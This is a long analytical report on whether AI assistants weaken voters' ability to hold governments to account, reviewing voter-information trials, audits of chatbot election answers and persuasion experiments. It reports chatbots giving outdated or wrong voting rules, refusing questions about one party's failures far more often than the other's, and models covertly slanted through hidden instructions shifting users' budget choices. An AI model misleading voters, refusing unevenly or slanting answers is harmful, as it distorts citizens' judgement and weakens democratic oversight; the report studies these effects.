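If information has this effect, campaigners should be able to improve elections by telling voters how their politicians have performed. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, tested this in six coordinated trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. A seventh, in India, was not completed. The researchers chose their main analysis before seeing any results and committed to publishing whatever they found.

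Within two months of an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters accurate information about an incumbent or the incumbent's party, using leaflets, text messages or videos. In Benin, for example, voters learned how often their representative took part in parliamentary sessions compared with other members. The researchers counted the information as good news if it was better than the voter had expected, and as bad news if it was worse.

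Good news raised support for the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points, and bad news, which should have lowered it, raised it by 0.4 points. Neither effect was distinguishable from zero. On average, the information also didn't change what voters thought of politicians' honesty or effort, so the feedback loop failed at its third link, where voters judge what they have heard.

These results don't rule out modest effects, however. The trials had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it changed at least about five votes in every hundred. In San Diego, five pothole complaints lost an incumbent about one point. In Brazil, each additional violation reduced the mayor's winning margin by 3.4 points, equivalent to a swing of about 1.7 points in a two-candidate race. Dunning and colleagues could easily have missed effects of that size, and their margin of error for bad news includes a loss of 2.8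 points.

A less prominent result from the same project may tell us more about the starting level of responsiveness. Before most of the trials, researchers asked voters to rate their politicians on the same scale as the information they planned to hand out. Across the trials, the correlation between voters' beliefs and the record was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Voters knew almost nothing about these parts of the record, so a bad source of information could have reduced their responsiveness very little. But the campaigners had picked facts that voters were unlikely to know, and people probably judge everyday problems such as potholes better than they judge parliamentary attendance.

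Some of the difference between these trials and the Brazilian audits may come from how voters heard the news. Radio hosts and rival candidates talked about the audits in public, whereas a leaflet or text message reached one person at a time. Three of the trials also presented the information at public gatherings. Good news then raised support substantially, although most of that effect came from one trial. Bad news still made no clear difference. In Mexico, where the researchers reached most households in the chosen precincts, official returns showed that the information helped incumbents less where it revealed more wrongdoing.

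An AI assistant also answers one person at a time, so if private information rarely changes votes, an assistant may have little effect on elections, whether its answers are accurate or slanted. But the voters in these trials received a message they hadn't asked for, shortly before an election. Someone who chooses to consult an assistant throughout a mayor's term may give its answers more weight.

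The trials also tested the effect of giving voters one more piece of information, so they don't show what happens when voters and politicians lose a source they are both used to. The congressional study is a better guide to that, and it suggests that politicians would put in less effort even if few voters noticed the change.

### Whether voters punish the right things

In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that governments often lose votes over events they had nothing to do with. Their best-known example is from New Jersey, where sharks killed four people in the summer of 1916. They estimated that President Wilson lost about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November because of the attacks. They also found that governments lost votes after droughts and floods.

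Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall challenged the shark result in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They compared every fatal shark attack in American history with presidential election results from 1872 to 2012 and found little sign that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also shrank when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. Achen and Bartels defended their result in a published response.

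Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg made a different objection in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018). A mayor doesn't cause a flood, but the flood can reveal whether she maintained the drains. Voters who turn against her afterwards may have learned something about her that they would not have learned in dry weather. Evidence that incumbents lose votes after disasters is therefore not enough to show that voters are irrational.

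The effects of droughts and floods can therefore be interpreted in more than one way, and the shark attacks look like a weak example. But Achen and Bartels also make a broader argument that depends on neither. Bagg's *The Power of the Multitude* summarises it as the claim that most people support a party because people like them belong to it, not because they have compared policies or records. Such voters would have a low g, so influences such as a scandal or a drought would decide many elections.

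If voters already judge governments poorly, there is less reason to worry that AI will make their judgement worse. AI might even improve it, for example if voters asked whether a mayor could have prevented a flood.

### What elections do even if voters judge badly

Bagg accepts much of the evidence against voters but still defends elections. He argues that elections are valuable mainly because they make it harder for those in power to entrench themselves.

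He reaches this view by looking at the alternatives. One is to choose leaders on merit, as the philosopher Daniel Bell has proposed. The people at the top would then decide what counts as merit and could promote their allies. Another is to make citizens pass a test before they can vote, as the philosopher Jason Brennan has suggested. The party in power would then have a strong incentive to write a test its own supporters were likely to pass. Competitive elections in which everyone can vote deny politicians both tools, even if voters know little.

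Elected politicians also try to entrench themselves, for example by redrawing districts. Bagg names three things that restrain them. Politicians can't be sure of winning, so they have to consider what their opponents might do to them with the same powers. An organised opposition can resist. And some people, especially lawyers and journalists, are committed to the rules on principle.

This argument has an advantage over defences of democracy that rely on Condorcet's jury theorem because it doesn't depend on voters making independent judgements. A shared information source would undermine those defences. Bagg doesn't discuss AI, but researchers can test whether each of his three restraints still works when most voters share a source.

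Some kinds of shared error leave election outcomes uncertain. If an assistant's mistakes favoured the government in one election and the opposition in the next, politicians would still have to fear defeat, even though the results would be a poor measure of their records. A bias that always favoured whoever was in office would be worse. In the toy model, if a government has θ = 0 and b varies between elections with a standard deviation of 0.1, the government loses half the time when b averages zero. It loses about 16% of the time if AI raises the average to 0.1, and about 2% of the time if AI raises it to 0.2.

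Opposition parties need voters to hear about them, and older sources already favoured incumbents. In Snyder and Strömberg's data, better newspaper coverage increased voters' ability to name the incumbent almost three times as much as their ability to name the challenger. This may be part of why incumbents gained a percentage point. American elections still remained competitive, so a shared source slightly biased towards familiar names probably wouldn't be enough to entrench anyone.

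The third restraint depends partly on journalists, and there will be fewer of them if assistants take readers away from newspapers. Bagg also warns that concentrated private power tends to end in control of the state, and he wants governments to be able to break it up first. A company whose assistant informed most voters would be a good candidate for breaking up. The assistant would be most dangerous if the government could influence what it told voters, because politicians could then reduce the uncertainty that is supposed to restrain them.

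Bagg's argument therefore still holds if voters share a source that is merely inaccurate, but not if that source reliably helps whoever holds office. Even when the argument holds, elections offer little protection against a loss of human influence that all the main parties accept. If the government and the opposition both want to replace benefits caseworkers with software, voters can remove the government and still get the software.

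### What AI replaces

The effect of AI also depends on what people would have used without it. Snyder and Strömberg noted in 2008 that many American communities had lost their newspapers, and predicted that this would make voters less informed and politicians less accountable. The decline has continued, and *The State of Local News* (2025), from Northwestern University's Medill journalism school, reports that more than 200 counties have no local news source. Even where newspapers survive, they may barely cover some parts of government. Voters' knowledge of their state legislators is "dismally low", according to Political Science Now's *How Local News Shapes Local Politics*.

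For someone in one of those counties, an assistant may not replace any existing source of local news. It may also have little to offer, because it can't summarise a council meeting that no reporter attended and no one wrote up. Snyder and Strömberg made a similar point about the early internet, where publishing was cheap but finding out what a local politician had done cost as much as before.

Suppose 60% of voters follow good local news and have a g of 0.6, while the other 40% follow none and have a g of 0.1. The average is 0.4. Suppose also that anyone who relies on AI has a g of 0.3. If only the people without news switch to AI, the average rises to 0.48. If only the news readers switch, it falls to 0.22, and if everyone does, it falls to 0.3. The same assistant can therefore strengthen or weaken the electorate's judgement, depending on who uses it and what they give up.

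A fair test would compare voters who use AI with similar voters who learn about policy as they otherwise would, even if that means not at all. Researchers could assign access to AI at random and then check which sources people stopped using. Giving the control group a carefully prepared account of the government's record would make AI look worse than it is, since hardly anyone reads such an account before voting. Trials that compare AI with web search are useful for studying people who would otherwise have searched, but not those who wouldn't have looked anything up.

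The test would also need many more participants than most experiments have, because even with 24,000 observations, Dunning and colleagues could not reliably detect a change of one or two votes in a hundred.

If voters in 2026 know less about their representatives than voters did in 1996, elections may well have become worse at correcting governments, but newspaper closures could explain the whole decline. To attribute it to AI, researchers would have to show that voters know less, or respond less to what governments do, than they would have in 2026 without AI. They would also have to include in AI's effect any newspaper closures that happened because readers had moved to AI. A trial that gives assistants to a few hundred people can't measure the effect of those closures, because the control group has lost the same newspapers.

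## Measuring how many voters use AI for policy information and how accurate it is

AI's effect on the electoral feedback loop depends on how many voters it reaches (m) and how good its information is. Pollsters and auditors tried to measure both before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026.

### How many people ask chatbots about elections

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,273 American adults between 12 and 18 October. About half of American adults use chatbots, but only 8% said they were using one to find information about the elections. Pew asked that 8% what they were looking for, and the last column of the table converts their answers into shares of all adults.

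| What they used chatbots to find | Share of the 8% | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|
| Where candidates stand on the issues | 76% | about 6% |
| Whether things they had heard about candidates or issues were accurate | 71% | about 6% |
| Candidates' lives and careers | 65% | about 5% |
| Suggestions for how to vote | 40% | about 3% |
| How to register, where to vote or how to vote by mail | 40% | about 3% |

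Pew's list doesn't include what the government has done since the last election. Some of these people probably asked about that too, since a question about a senator's career can cover her record, but the survey can't show how many.

Pew found that 11% of adults under 50 used chatbots for election information, compared with 4% of older adults. Because Pew counted adults rather than voters, the share among voters could be higher or lower. Younger people vote less often, which would lower it, but people who look up candidates are probably more likely to vote, which would raise it.

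Surveys with broader questions give higher figures. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May 2026 Change Research survey of 1,892 people, in which 15% of voters said they planned to seek political information from chatbots. Some may not follow through, and the firm recruited people through online ads and text messages, which may have over-represented those comfortable with technology. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to search for election information. That figure may include people who counted search summaries as AI tools or who had used an AI tool only once.

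The British estimate for 2024, up to 13% of eligible voters, is higher than Pew's figure for America two years later, which doesn't show that British voters relied on chatbots more, because the two surveys covered different topics. The British survey covered politics and current affairs in general, according to *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Pew asked about a single election. General use is growing. *Polistemics* cites a 2025 survey by Simon and colleagues in which 24% of people used generative AI to look for information every week, twice the share of a year earlier.

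### AI summaries in ordinary search

People also encounter AI without opening a chatbot. Google puts an AI summary above many of its search results, and 60% of American adults say they read these summaries, according to *AI and Elections* (2026) by States United, an American group that works on election rules. That is more than seven times Pew's figure for chatbots.

Self-reports are a poor guide to how many voters get policy information from AI. *Voters are using AI to fact check* points out that voters see much AI output without recognising it as AI. Someone who reads an AI-written paragraph at the top of a search page may remember only having googled the question.

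The 60% figure could also be far too high for politics, because it covers summaries on every subject. Midway through States United's study, on about 2 February 2026, Google began answering many election questions with only a list of links instead of a summary, which had averaged about 225 words. It did this on and off over the following weeks, and spot checks suggested that other subjects still got summaries. A person who read AI summaries every day might therefore have seen none about the election for part of that month.

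Pew's 8% leaves out people who get political information from search summaries, and the 60% includes people who have read summaries only on nonpolitical subjects, such as recipes, so neither number is m. A better measure would come from volunteers who let researchers record which AI answers appear on their screens and which other sources they read on the same subject. A single survey goes out of date whenever a company changes its search page. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that policymakers and the public need continuous monitoring to understand how AI systems affect politics.

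### Local races

Voters may use AI much more for races that get little news coverage than a national average suggests. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* draws on interviews with several voters who relied on chatbots for contests near the bottom of the ballot. A software executive in Nashville used them for local candidates but not for House or Senate races. Some users said the decline of local media had left them with few other options.

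Interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that m varies by office. It might be 8% for a Senate race and several times that among people who take any interest in a county commission. Assistants also have the fewest sources to work from in local races like these.

One of the interviews shows how a lack of information about a challenger can favour an incumbent, even if the assistant answers accurately. A graphic designer in West Virginia asked ChatGPT about the Senate candidates' views on immigration. It listed bills and policies that the sitting senator had supported. It had found less about her challenger, and it wrote that it had avoided assigning her the usual Democratic positions without evidence. That was accurate, but the user still learned more about the incumbent, much as readers did in Snyder and Strömberg's study of newspapers.

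### What auditors asked, and what they found

In an audit, researchers put a fixed set of questions to several AI systems and score the answers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and online manipulation, documented its audit in unusual detail in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026). For each of ten states, ISD's researchers wrote 15 ordinary voter questions, on subjects such as registration and mail voting, and five loaded questions based on false or disputed claims. In June 2026 they put each question to six models, once in English and once in Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers.

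Before scoring the ordinary questions, the researchers wrote a complete answer to each from official sources. An AI model then flagged possible faults in the AI answers, and seven analysts rated each answer as complete and accurate, incomplete, outdated or wrong. They marked an answer incomplete if its main point was correct but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.

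In English, 71% of the answers were complete and accurate, about 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with 89% complete and accurate, and Meta's Muse Spark did worst, with 61%. In Spanish, the share of complete and accurate answers fell to 55%, mostly because the answers left more out. The researchers deliberately picked states with recent rule changes and disputes, so these results probably overstate the problem nationally.

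The most revealing result came from questions about Utah's mail ballots. Voters there are supposed to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot, but officials will still count it without them if the signature matches. The signature check appeared in 10 of 12 answers when the researchers asked directly about this rule, but in only 4 of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail. The systems could supply the fact but usually left it out unless the question pointed to it. If answers about a mayor follow the same pattern, a resident will usually hear about the shortfall in the city's pension fund only if she already knows to ask about it.

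In a second audit, Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit that researches democracy, tested seven AI products on real voters' questions about subjects such as candidates' policy platforms, controversies and voting rules. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported the October results. Among answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% had an error that could mislead a voter. Across all subjects, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error. Anthropic's Claude did worst on voting questions, where about a third of its answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about a tenth of ChatGPT's.

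Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards might not have been active in the part of the test that IFPG ran through an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers send questions automatically. IFPG replied that, in an internal study, it had found Claude's API answers similar to those on Claude's website.

This reply may not fully meet the objection. According to States United, Claude shows people who ask about elections a banner that directs them to TurboVote, a voter information service. The banner is separate from the answer, so a comparison of the answers alone would miss it. But the banner doesn't correct a wrong deadline in the answer beneath it, and a user who trusts the answer has no reason to click.

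Meta made a similar complaint in 2024, when the AI Democracy Projects found that five models gave inaccurate election information more than half the time. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* quotes Meta's reply that one of the models, Llama 2, was a tool for developers and that its consumer chatbot mostly directed people to official sources. The ISD audit gives some reason to doubt that consumer products are always better. It tested Meta's model through the ordinary chatbot, because Meta offered no comparable API, and that model scored lowest.

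States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search in two rounds. In September and October 2025, it found errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses. The drop may not mean the tools improved, because the second round covered three states instead of six and asked different questions. It also included at least 79 responses in which Google returned only links, with no statements that could be wrong.

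The same answers were often incomplete. ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about who was running for governor. An answer that names only four of nine candidates can still contain no false statements. If the missing candidates are mostly little-known challengers, these omissions help the incumbent.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, tried to get chatbots to endorse conspiracy theories about elections. Its researchers posed as sympathetic users and kept pressing after the first answer. Every chatbot disputed every theory, often while praising the user's concern for elections. The Center's Lawrence Norden said in an interview for *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that he had feared the chatbots would end up agreeing with the user. ISD got a similar result with its loaded questions.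 The models rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and endorsed it in about 1%.

Norden expects chatbots to do worse on new claims that nobody has investigated yet. The ISD results are consistent with this, because the models did better on well-known fraud allegations than on vaguer concerns. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina. Both results are good news about disinformation, but they are little evidence of how an assistant handles a true but unflattering fact about a government.

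### Why the error rates range from 0% to 90%

The audits' headline results differ so much that a reader could use them to support almost any view. The table also includes Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026), which gives the Brennan Center's exact error rate, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), which reports a May test by Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI models.

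| Audit | Subject | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | Voting and candidates | A false claim | 0% |
| IFPG, October | Candidates and voting | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, October | Voting only | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Voting only | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| Brennan Center | Conspiracy theories | At least one factual error | 32.5% |
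| Forum AI, May | Elections | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, May | Elections | A failure of accuracy, balance or sourcing | 90% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the auditors counted. Forum AI's 90% includes answers that had the facts right but used poor sources or were poorly balanced. Longer answers also fail more often when a single error fails the whole answer. If 98% of an assistant's claims are correct and errors are independent, about 10% of its answers will contain an error when each makes five claims, and about 33% when each makes 20, even though the individual claims are equally reliable.

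It is therefore hard to know how much AI has improved since 2024. More than half of answers failed in the AI Democracy Projects' test early that year, but a team that included Heesoo Jang of the University of Massachusetts Amherst found inaccuracies in only about 10% of 107 ChatGPT answers from October 2024. Jang argues in WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026) that accuracy is too narrow a test, and that auditors should ask whether a factually correct answer confuses readers by omitting important context.

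### Whether AI systems make the same mistakes

The ISD audit allows a rough check on whether different systems share errors, because its researchers asked six models identical questions.

On some questions, most or all of the models made the same mistake. In Pennsylvania, all six gave the outdated answer, in at least one language, that election officials could reject a mail ballot solely because the date on the envelope was wrong or missing, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. In Arizona, five of the six gave an old deadline for correcting a signature. The researchers blame a shortage of up-to-date information that the models could easily find. In Ohio, by contrast, accuracy ranged from 83% for the best model to 30% for the worst. Errors were also uneven in the IFPG test, where Claude and Microsoft's Copilot accounted for three quarters of the clear ones.

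Models therefore seem to make the same errors when their sources are out of date, and different errors when some use good sources better than others. Adding more AI companies would help only with the second kind. The Nashville voter whom NPR interviewed checks one chatbot's answer against another's, but this too would help only with the second kind, because two chatbots that draw on the same outdated page will give the same answer.

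A government can also leave different AI assistants with the same gap in their information by changing its own website. Norden said many of the broken links in the Brennan Center's test led to federal pages that the current administration had taken down. Removing a page costs almost nothing and affects every assistant that relied on that page, whereas a government in Besley and Prat's model has to buy off news outlets one by one.

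### What happens when the evidence is unclear

Audits of live products mix errors from finding the wrong source with errors from misreporting a good one. Forum AI attributes more than 70% of the errors it found to the search for sources, according to TechRadar's *Según un nuevo estudio, los chatbots con IA se equivocaron*. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment that supports this. When researchers gave models summaries of relevant fact-checks, the best setup scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect, up from 0.27 without them.

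*Polistemics* tests the second kind of failure by handing the model its evidence directly. The benchmark works in four steps.

1. **Collect party positions.** The researchers took policy statements from Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and its Dutch counterpart, StemWijzer, together with each party's position and its reasons. They covered seven German and eight Dutch parties in the national elections of 2025, and used a language model to rewrite the reasons in a standard form.
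2. **Vary the evidence.** They prepared six versions of it, one clear and five with a particular defect.
3. **Ask the question.** Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash) explained each party's position in their own words.
4. **Score the answer.** Three smaller models answered yes-or-no questions about each response, and the majority decided. The questions covered whether the answer represented the evidence faithfully, whether it added praise or criticism, and whether it sounded as certain as the evidence allowed.

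The table gives the average German scores. Each score is the share of checks passed, averaged over the three standards, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that 80% of answers were correct.

| Evidence the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| A clear passage on the party's position | 97% |
| The same passage among four similar but irrelevant ones | within 1 point of 97% |
| The position of an ideologically distant party in its place | within 1 point of 97% |
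| No relevant passage | 86% |
| A vague passage | 85% |
| The original passage and a contradictory one | 80% |

If one passage says that a party wants a speed limit on motorways and another says that it opposes one, a good answer would describe both and point out the conflict. In the German test, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever passage came first, and Claude mentioned both without fully describing either. An answer that hides the conflict misrepresents the evidence and sounds too certain, so it loses marks on two standards. Impartiality averaged 98% overall. If it stayed near that level when passages conflicted, the other two standards must have averaged about 71%.

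Vague evidence caused similar problems, and the models acknowledged its limits in only 61% of cases. With no evidence at all, GPT always declined to answer. Claude and Qwen usually said that the evidence was missing but then often answered from memory, and when Claude did this, 93% of its answers matched the party's real position. *Polistemics* counts these answers from memory as failures because a party may have changed its position since the model was trained, but a voter might not consider a correct answer with a warning a failure.

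The models also softened the parties' language, especially that of the AfD and Die Linke, which are at opposite ends of German politics. If a summary makes parties sound more alike than they do in their own words, voters see less of the difference between them. But the judges agreed least on this measure, and no human checked their judgments. Scores were higher in the Dutch test, but the conditions ranked in the same order.

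For the electoral feedback loop, the 80% matters more than the 97%, because evidence about a government's record often conflicts, whereas a party's position is usually set out in an official text. For example, a minister may claim that a reform cut waiting times while the national auditor finds that they rose. Better search would give an assistant both documents, but *Polistemics* suggests that it might then present one document's claim as settled.

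### What the audits leave out

Errors about deadlines and polling places can keep people from voting, but they are weak evidence of how voters judge a government. They also probably affect few people. In Pew's survey, about 3% of adults used chatbots to find out how to vote. If each asked one question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead them, as in the IFPG test, about two in every thousand adults would get a potentially misleading answer.

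Such errors could still decide a close race if they mainly affected one party's supporters, which is plausible given the gap between English and Spanish answers. But if the errors kept equal proportions of the mayor's critics and admirers from voting, her share of the vote would stay the same. In the toy model, lost ballots can create a shared bias (b), but they don't make the remaining voters less responsive (g) to what the mayor has done.

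*Polistemics* comes closer to policy, but it tests what parties promise, which matters more to the "mandate" view of elections than to the feedback loop. Personal recommendations, which about 3% of adults sought from chatbots, may also draw attention away from the government's record. NPR posed as voters with different political views and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first, but after two or three prompts, four listed candidates who matched the user's stated views on issues such as abortion. A voter who follows such a list chooses candidates who share their views, whether or not the incumbent has governed well.

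Some of the IFPG and Forum AI questions concerned candidates' backgrounds, and Forum AI found fewer errors there than on voting procedures. But a count of errors doesn't measure how much the answers left out. AFP's account of the study gives no example of an error about a candidate's record. The closest is an error about a career. When researchers asked Claude why voters should elect Representative Don Davis of North Carolina, it said he had been a school superintendent, a job someone else had held.

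Auditors have a practical reason to concentrate on procedures. They can check a deadline against the state's election website, because the office that publishes it also enforces it. A government's website is much less reliable on whether the government has done well. An auditor who checked answers against it would rate an assistant as fully accurate for repeating the government's press releases.

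Procedures are also unusually well documented. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to civic matters that get less attention from officials and journalists. Few voters feel able to catch mistakes themselves. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll from July and August, only one American in five said it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate.

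To audit AI answers about politicians' performance, researchers would need an independent measure of that performance. For example, they could choose 50 cities where engineers had scored the roads from 0 to 10, and ask several AI assistants how well each mayor had maintained them. Readers from elsewhere could then use the answers to rate each mayor on the same scale. If the engineers' scores ran from 3 to 9 but the readers' ratings rose only from 6 to 7, the answers would convey about a sixth of the difference between good and bad roads. The researchers could repeat the exercise with local news reports, where any existed, to see whether AI informed readers less accurately than the source it replaced.

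## Testing whether AI use helps or harms voters' judgement

An assistant's answers, whether right or wrong, can influence an election only if they affect what voters believe. Audits of the answers can't show this, so researchers have to measure what people think before and after they use an assistant. The experiments in this section test ordinary assistants that no campaign controls.

### Chatbots compared with web search

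Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* that up to 13% of eligible British voters used chatbots for politics in 2024. They surveyed 2,499 adults in the four days after the general election. When they asked people to list their sources of political information, 9% named chatbots, 54% named television and 29% named internet search.

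The same team then ran a randomised trial with 1,147 British residents. Participants rated how far they agreed with 16 statements, half true and half false, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They researched two of these topics, chosen at random, using either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. Changes in their ratings on the other two topics showed how much ratings would have changed without research.

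Research with either a chatbot or a search engine made people believe true statements more and false ones less. This gain was 0.26 on the statistical model's scale, and only 0.02 larger with a chatbot than with a search engine. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, compared with 20 for search engine users.

The paper's title overstates these results. The 95% interval for the difference between the tools runs from −0.09 to 0.13. The researchers had decided in advance to treat differences between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and the interval extends past both ends of that range, so the trial didn't show that the tools were equivalent. Chatbots could have been about a third less effective than search, or 50% more effective. The trial found no sign of harm, but it can't rule out a moderate amount.

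Some people in the search group may have read AI summaries on their results pages, which would make the two groups more alike. The chatbots were older models that mostly couldn't search the web, so current ones might do better.

Everyone in that trial had to look something up, whereas many voters would not have bothered. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey ran two nationally representative experiments in the United States, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, that included a group with no help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than that group and about as much as people who used Google. This is a gain for voters who would otherwise have looked up nothing, and crime rates are part of what voters judge a government on.

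### Advice on which party to support

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* tested whether a model could match voters with parties that share their views. It used a survey of 6,022 Germans taken after they had voted in the 2025 federal election. Respondents stated their positions on taxes and social spending, immigration, and climate policy on a scale from 1 to 11, and rated the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash these answers and asked it to choose a party for each person.

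They scored each choice by multiplying the distance between voter and party on each issue by the importance the voter gave that issue, then adding up the results. A voter who is two points from a party on an issue she rates 5 loses ten points, and a voter who agrees with the party exactly loses none. The parties' positions came from a survey of political scientists.

For just over half of the sample, Gemini picked a party closer to the voter's views than the one she had supported. For about a third it picked the same party, and for about 12% it picked a worse match. The average improvement was equivalent to being about a point and a half closer on one issue of the highest importance. The gain was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, so the advice would most help the voters who usually have the most trouble finding a good match.

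The researchers also used the experts' data to calculate the best match for each voter, and Gemini recommended the same party in just under 70% of cases. It recommended the AfD to 29% of the sample, compared with 19% in the expert match, and Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5%. When it was wrong, it usually chose a party on the same side of politics as the best match, for example by recommending the AfD to voters whose best match was the Christian Democrats.

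No voter in this study received advice, so the results can't show how many would have followed it. Real users also don't describe themselves as an 8 on immigration with an importance of 4, and the study's three issues leave out much of what people vote on.

They also leave out the government's record. The researchers note that the liberal FDP may have lost support because it was part of the unpopular outgoing coalition. A voter who agreed with the FDP but wanted to punish it would count as badly matched, although the feedback loop depends on voters punishing governments they think have done badly. If everyone followed such advice, parliament might represent voters' opinions better, but governments might also have less to fear from governing badly.

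### A slant the user does not notice

In the British survey, 62% of people who had used chatbots for politics thought the chatbots were politically neutral. A slanted assistant could therefore influence many users who see no reason to be on guard.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) tested this with 935 registered American voters while Joe Biden and Donald Trump were the expected candidates. 695 voters discussed the two men's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 for five exchanges, and the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. The researchers didn't ask the models to persuade anyone, but all three tended to favour Biden. Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the task to show how far they leaned towards each.

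Biden's average share rose from 50.8 to 52.4 points among people who talked to a model. Compared with the control group, the effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model. The paper's headline result is that Biden's lead among participants grew from 0.7% to 4.6%. The shift in points is a better measure of how much people changed their minds, because the lead counts anyone above 50 points as a full vote. An undecided person who moved from 50 to 51 was counted as a new Biden voter.

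Some of the movement towards Biden could have come from reading about policy, because the control group wrote down their thoughts and received no new information. A search engine might have produced it too. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, researching a topic moved people's opinions in a progressive direction by about the same amount whether they used a chatbot or a search engine.

Potter and colleagues also found that, across 18 models and 45 topics, models refused 35.6% of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies but only 16.9% of the same questions about Trump's. Biden was president at the time, so a voter who asked about the government's failures was more likely to get no answer. If refusals increase when a government has done worse, they lower responsiveness (g) as well as adding shared bias (b), even though they contain no false statements.

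The bias seems to have depended on the party rather than on whether it was in office, since models also favoured Labour over the Conservatives in a British version of the test. Such a bias helps one party's governments and hurts the other's.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of a stronger slant by giving GPT-3.5 hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. The researchers randomly assigned 299 Democrats and Republicans to one version. In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare, and could change their budget after consulting the model.

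Both groups moved towards the model's political bias, even when it opposed their own views. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut spending on public safety by 6.6 percentage points on average and raised spending on education by 5.0. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut education by 5.7 points and raised spending on veterans by 5.5. The versions used similar persuasive techniques but emphasised different themes, such as fairness in one and security in another, so a fact-checker could have found little to correct.

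About 54% of people who used a slanted version recognised the slant, and they changed their budgets about as much as those who missed it. This suggests that a warning label might not help much. But the comparison is weak, because the sample was small and people who spot a slant may differ in other ways from people who don't.

These experiments used models that are now old. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment, and the paper's current version includes models from 2026, such as Grok 4.3 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. The researchers asked 1,523 Americans whether they supported proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Some participants talked with a model for three minutes before answering, and the others did not. For each topic, the researchers had picked models whose own answers leaned clearly left or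 right.

When these models simply discussed the proposal, their leanings had no detectable effect. The estimated movement towards the model's side was −0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error excluded the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to call meaningful. Only models told to argue for a side changed people's answers. *Polistemics* cites Aldahoul and colleagues as evidence that purely informational conversations shift opinions, but the current version of their paper no longer supports that.

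The result is weaker evidence against the earlier Biden experiment than it seems. The study's main test compared left-leaning models with right-leaning ones, so it would miss a shift that both caused in the same direction. Separate comparisons with people who had no conversation or a balanced one showed no such shift, but they were less precise. Their margins of error would allow a leftward shift of about five percentage points in someone otherwise evenly split, which is more than the effect Potter and colleagues found.

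The likely effect on an election is small even if the older estimate is right. If the 8% of American adults who used chatbots for election information in October 2026 each moved two points in the same direction, the national vote would move by about 0.16 of a point. Repeated conversations could add up to more, or the effect of each could fade within days. Neither experiment followed people long enough to tell.

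Most political conversations with AI are also unlike these experiments. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined records of real use and found that seeking information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of what users did with political material. Much of this was practical help with public institutions, such as paperwork.

This kind of help could weaken the feedback loop in a way none of the experiments tested. Someone who spends three evenings on a badly designed benefits form learns something about the government that designed it. If an assistant completes the form in ten minutes, she gets her benefits sooner but has less reason to complain or vote differently. She also has less personal experience that might correct a bad AI summary.

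### Flattery and false confidence

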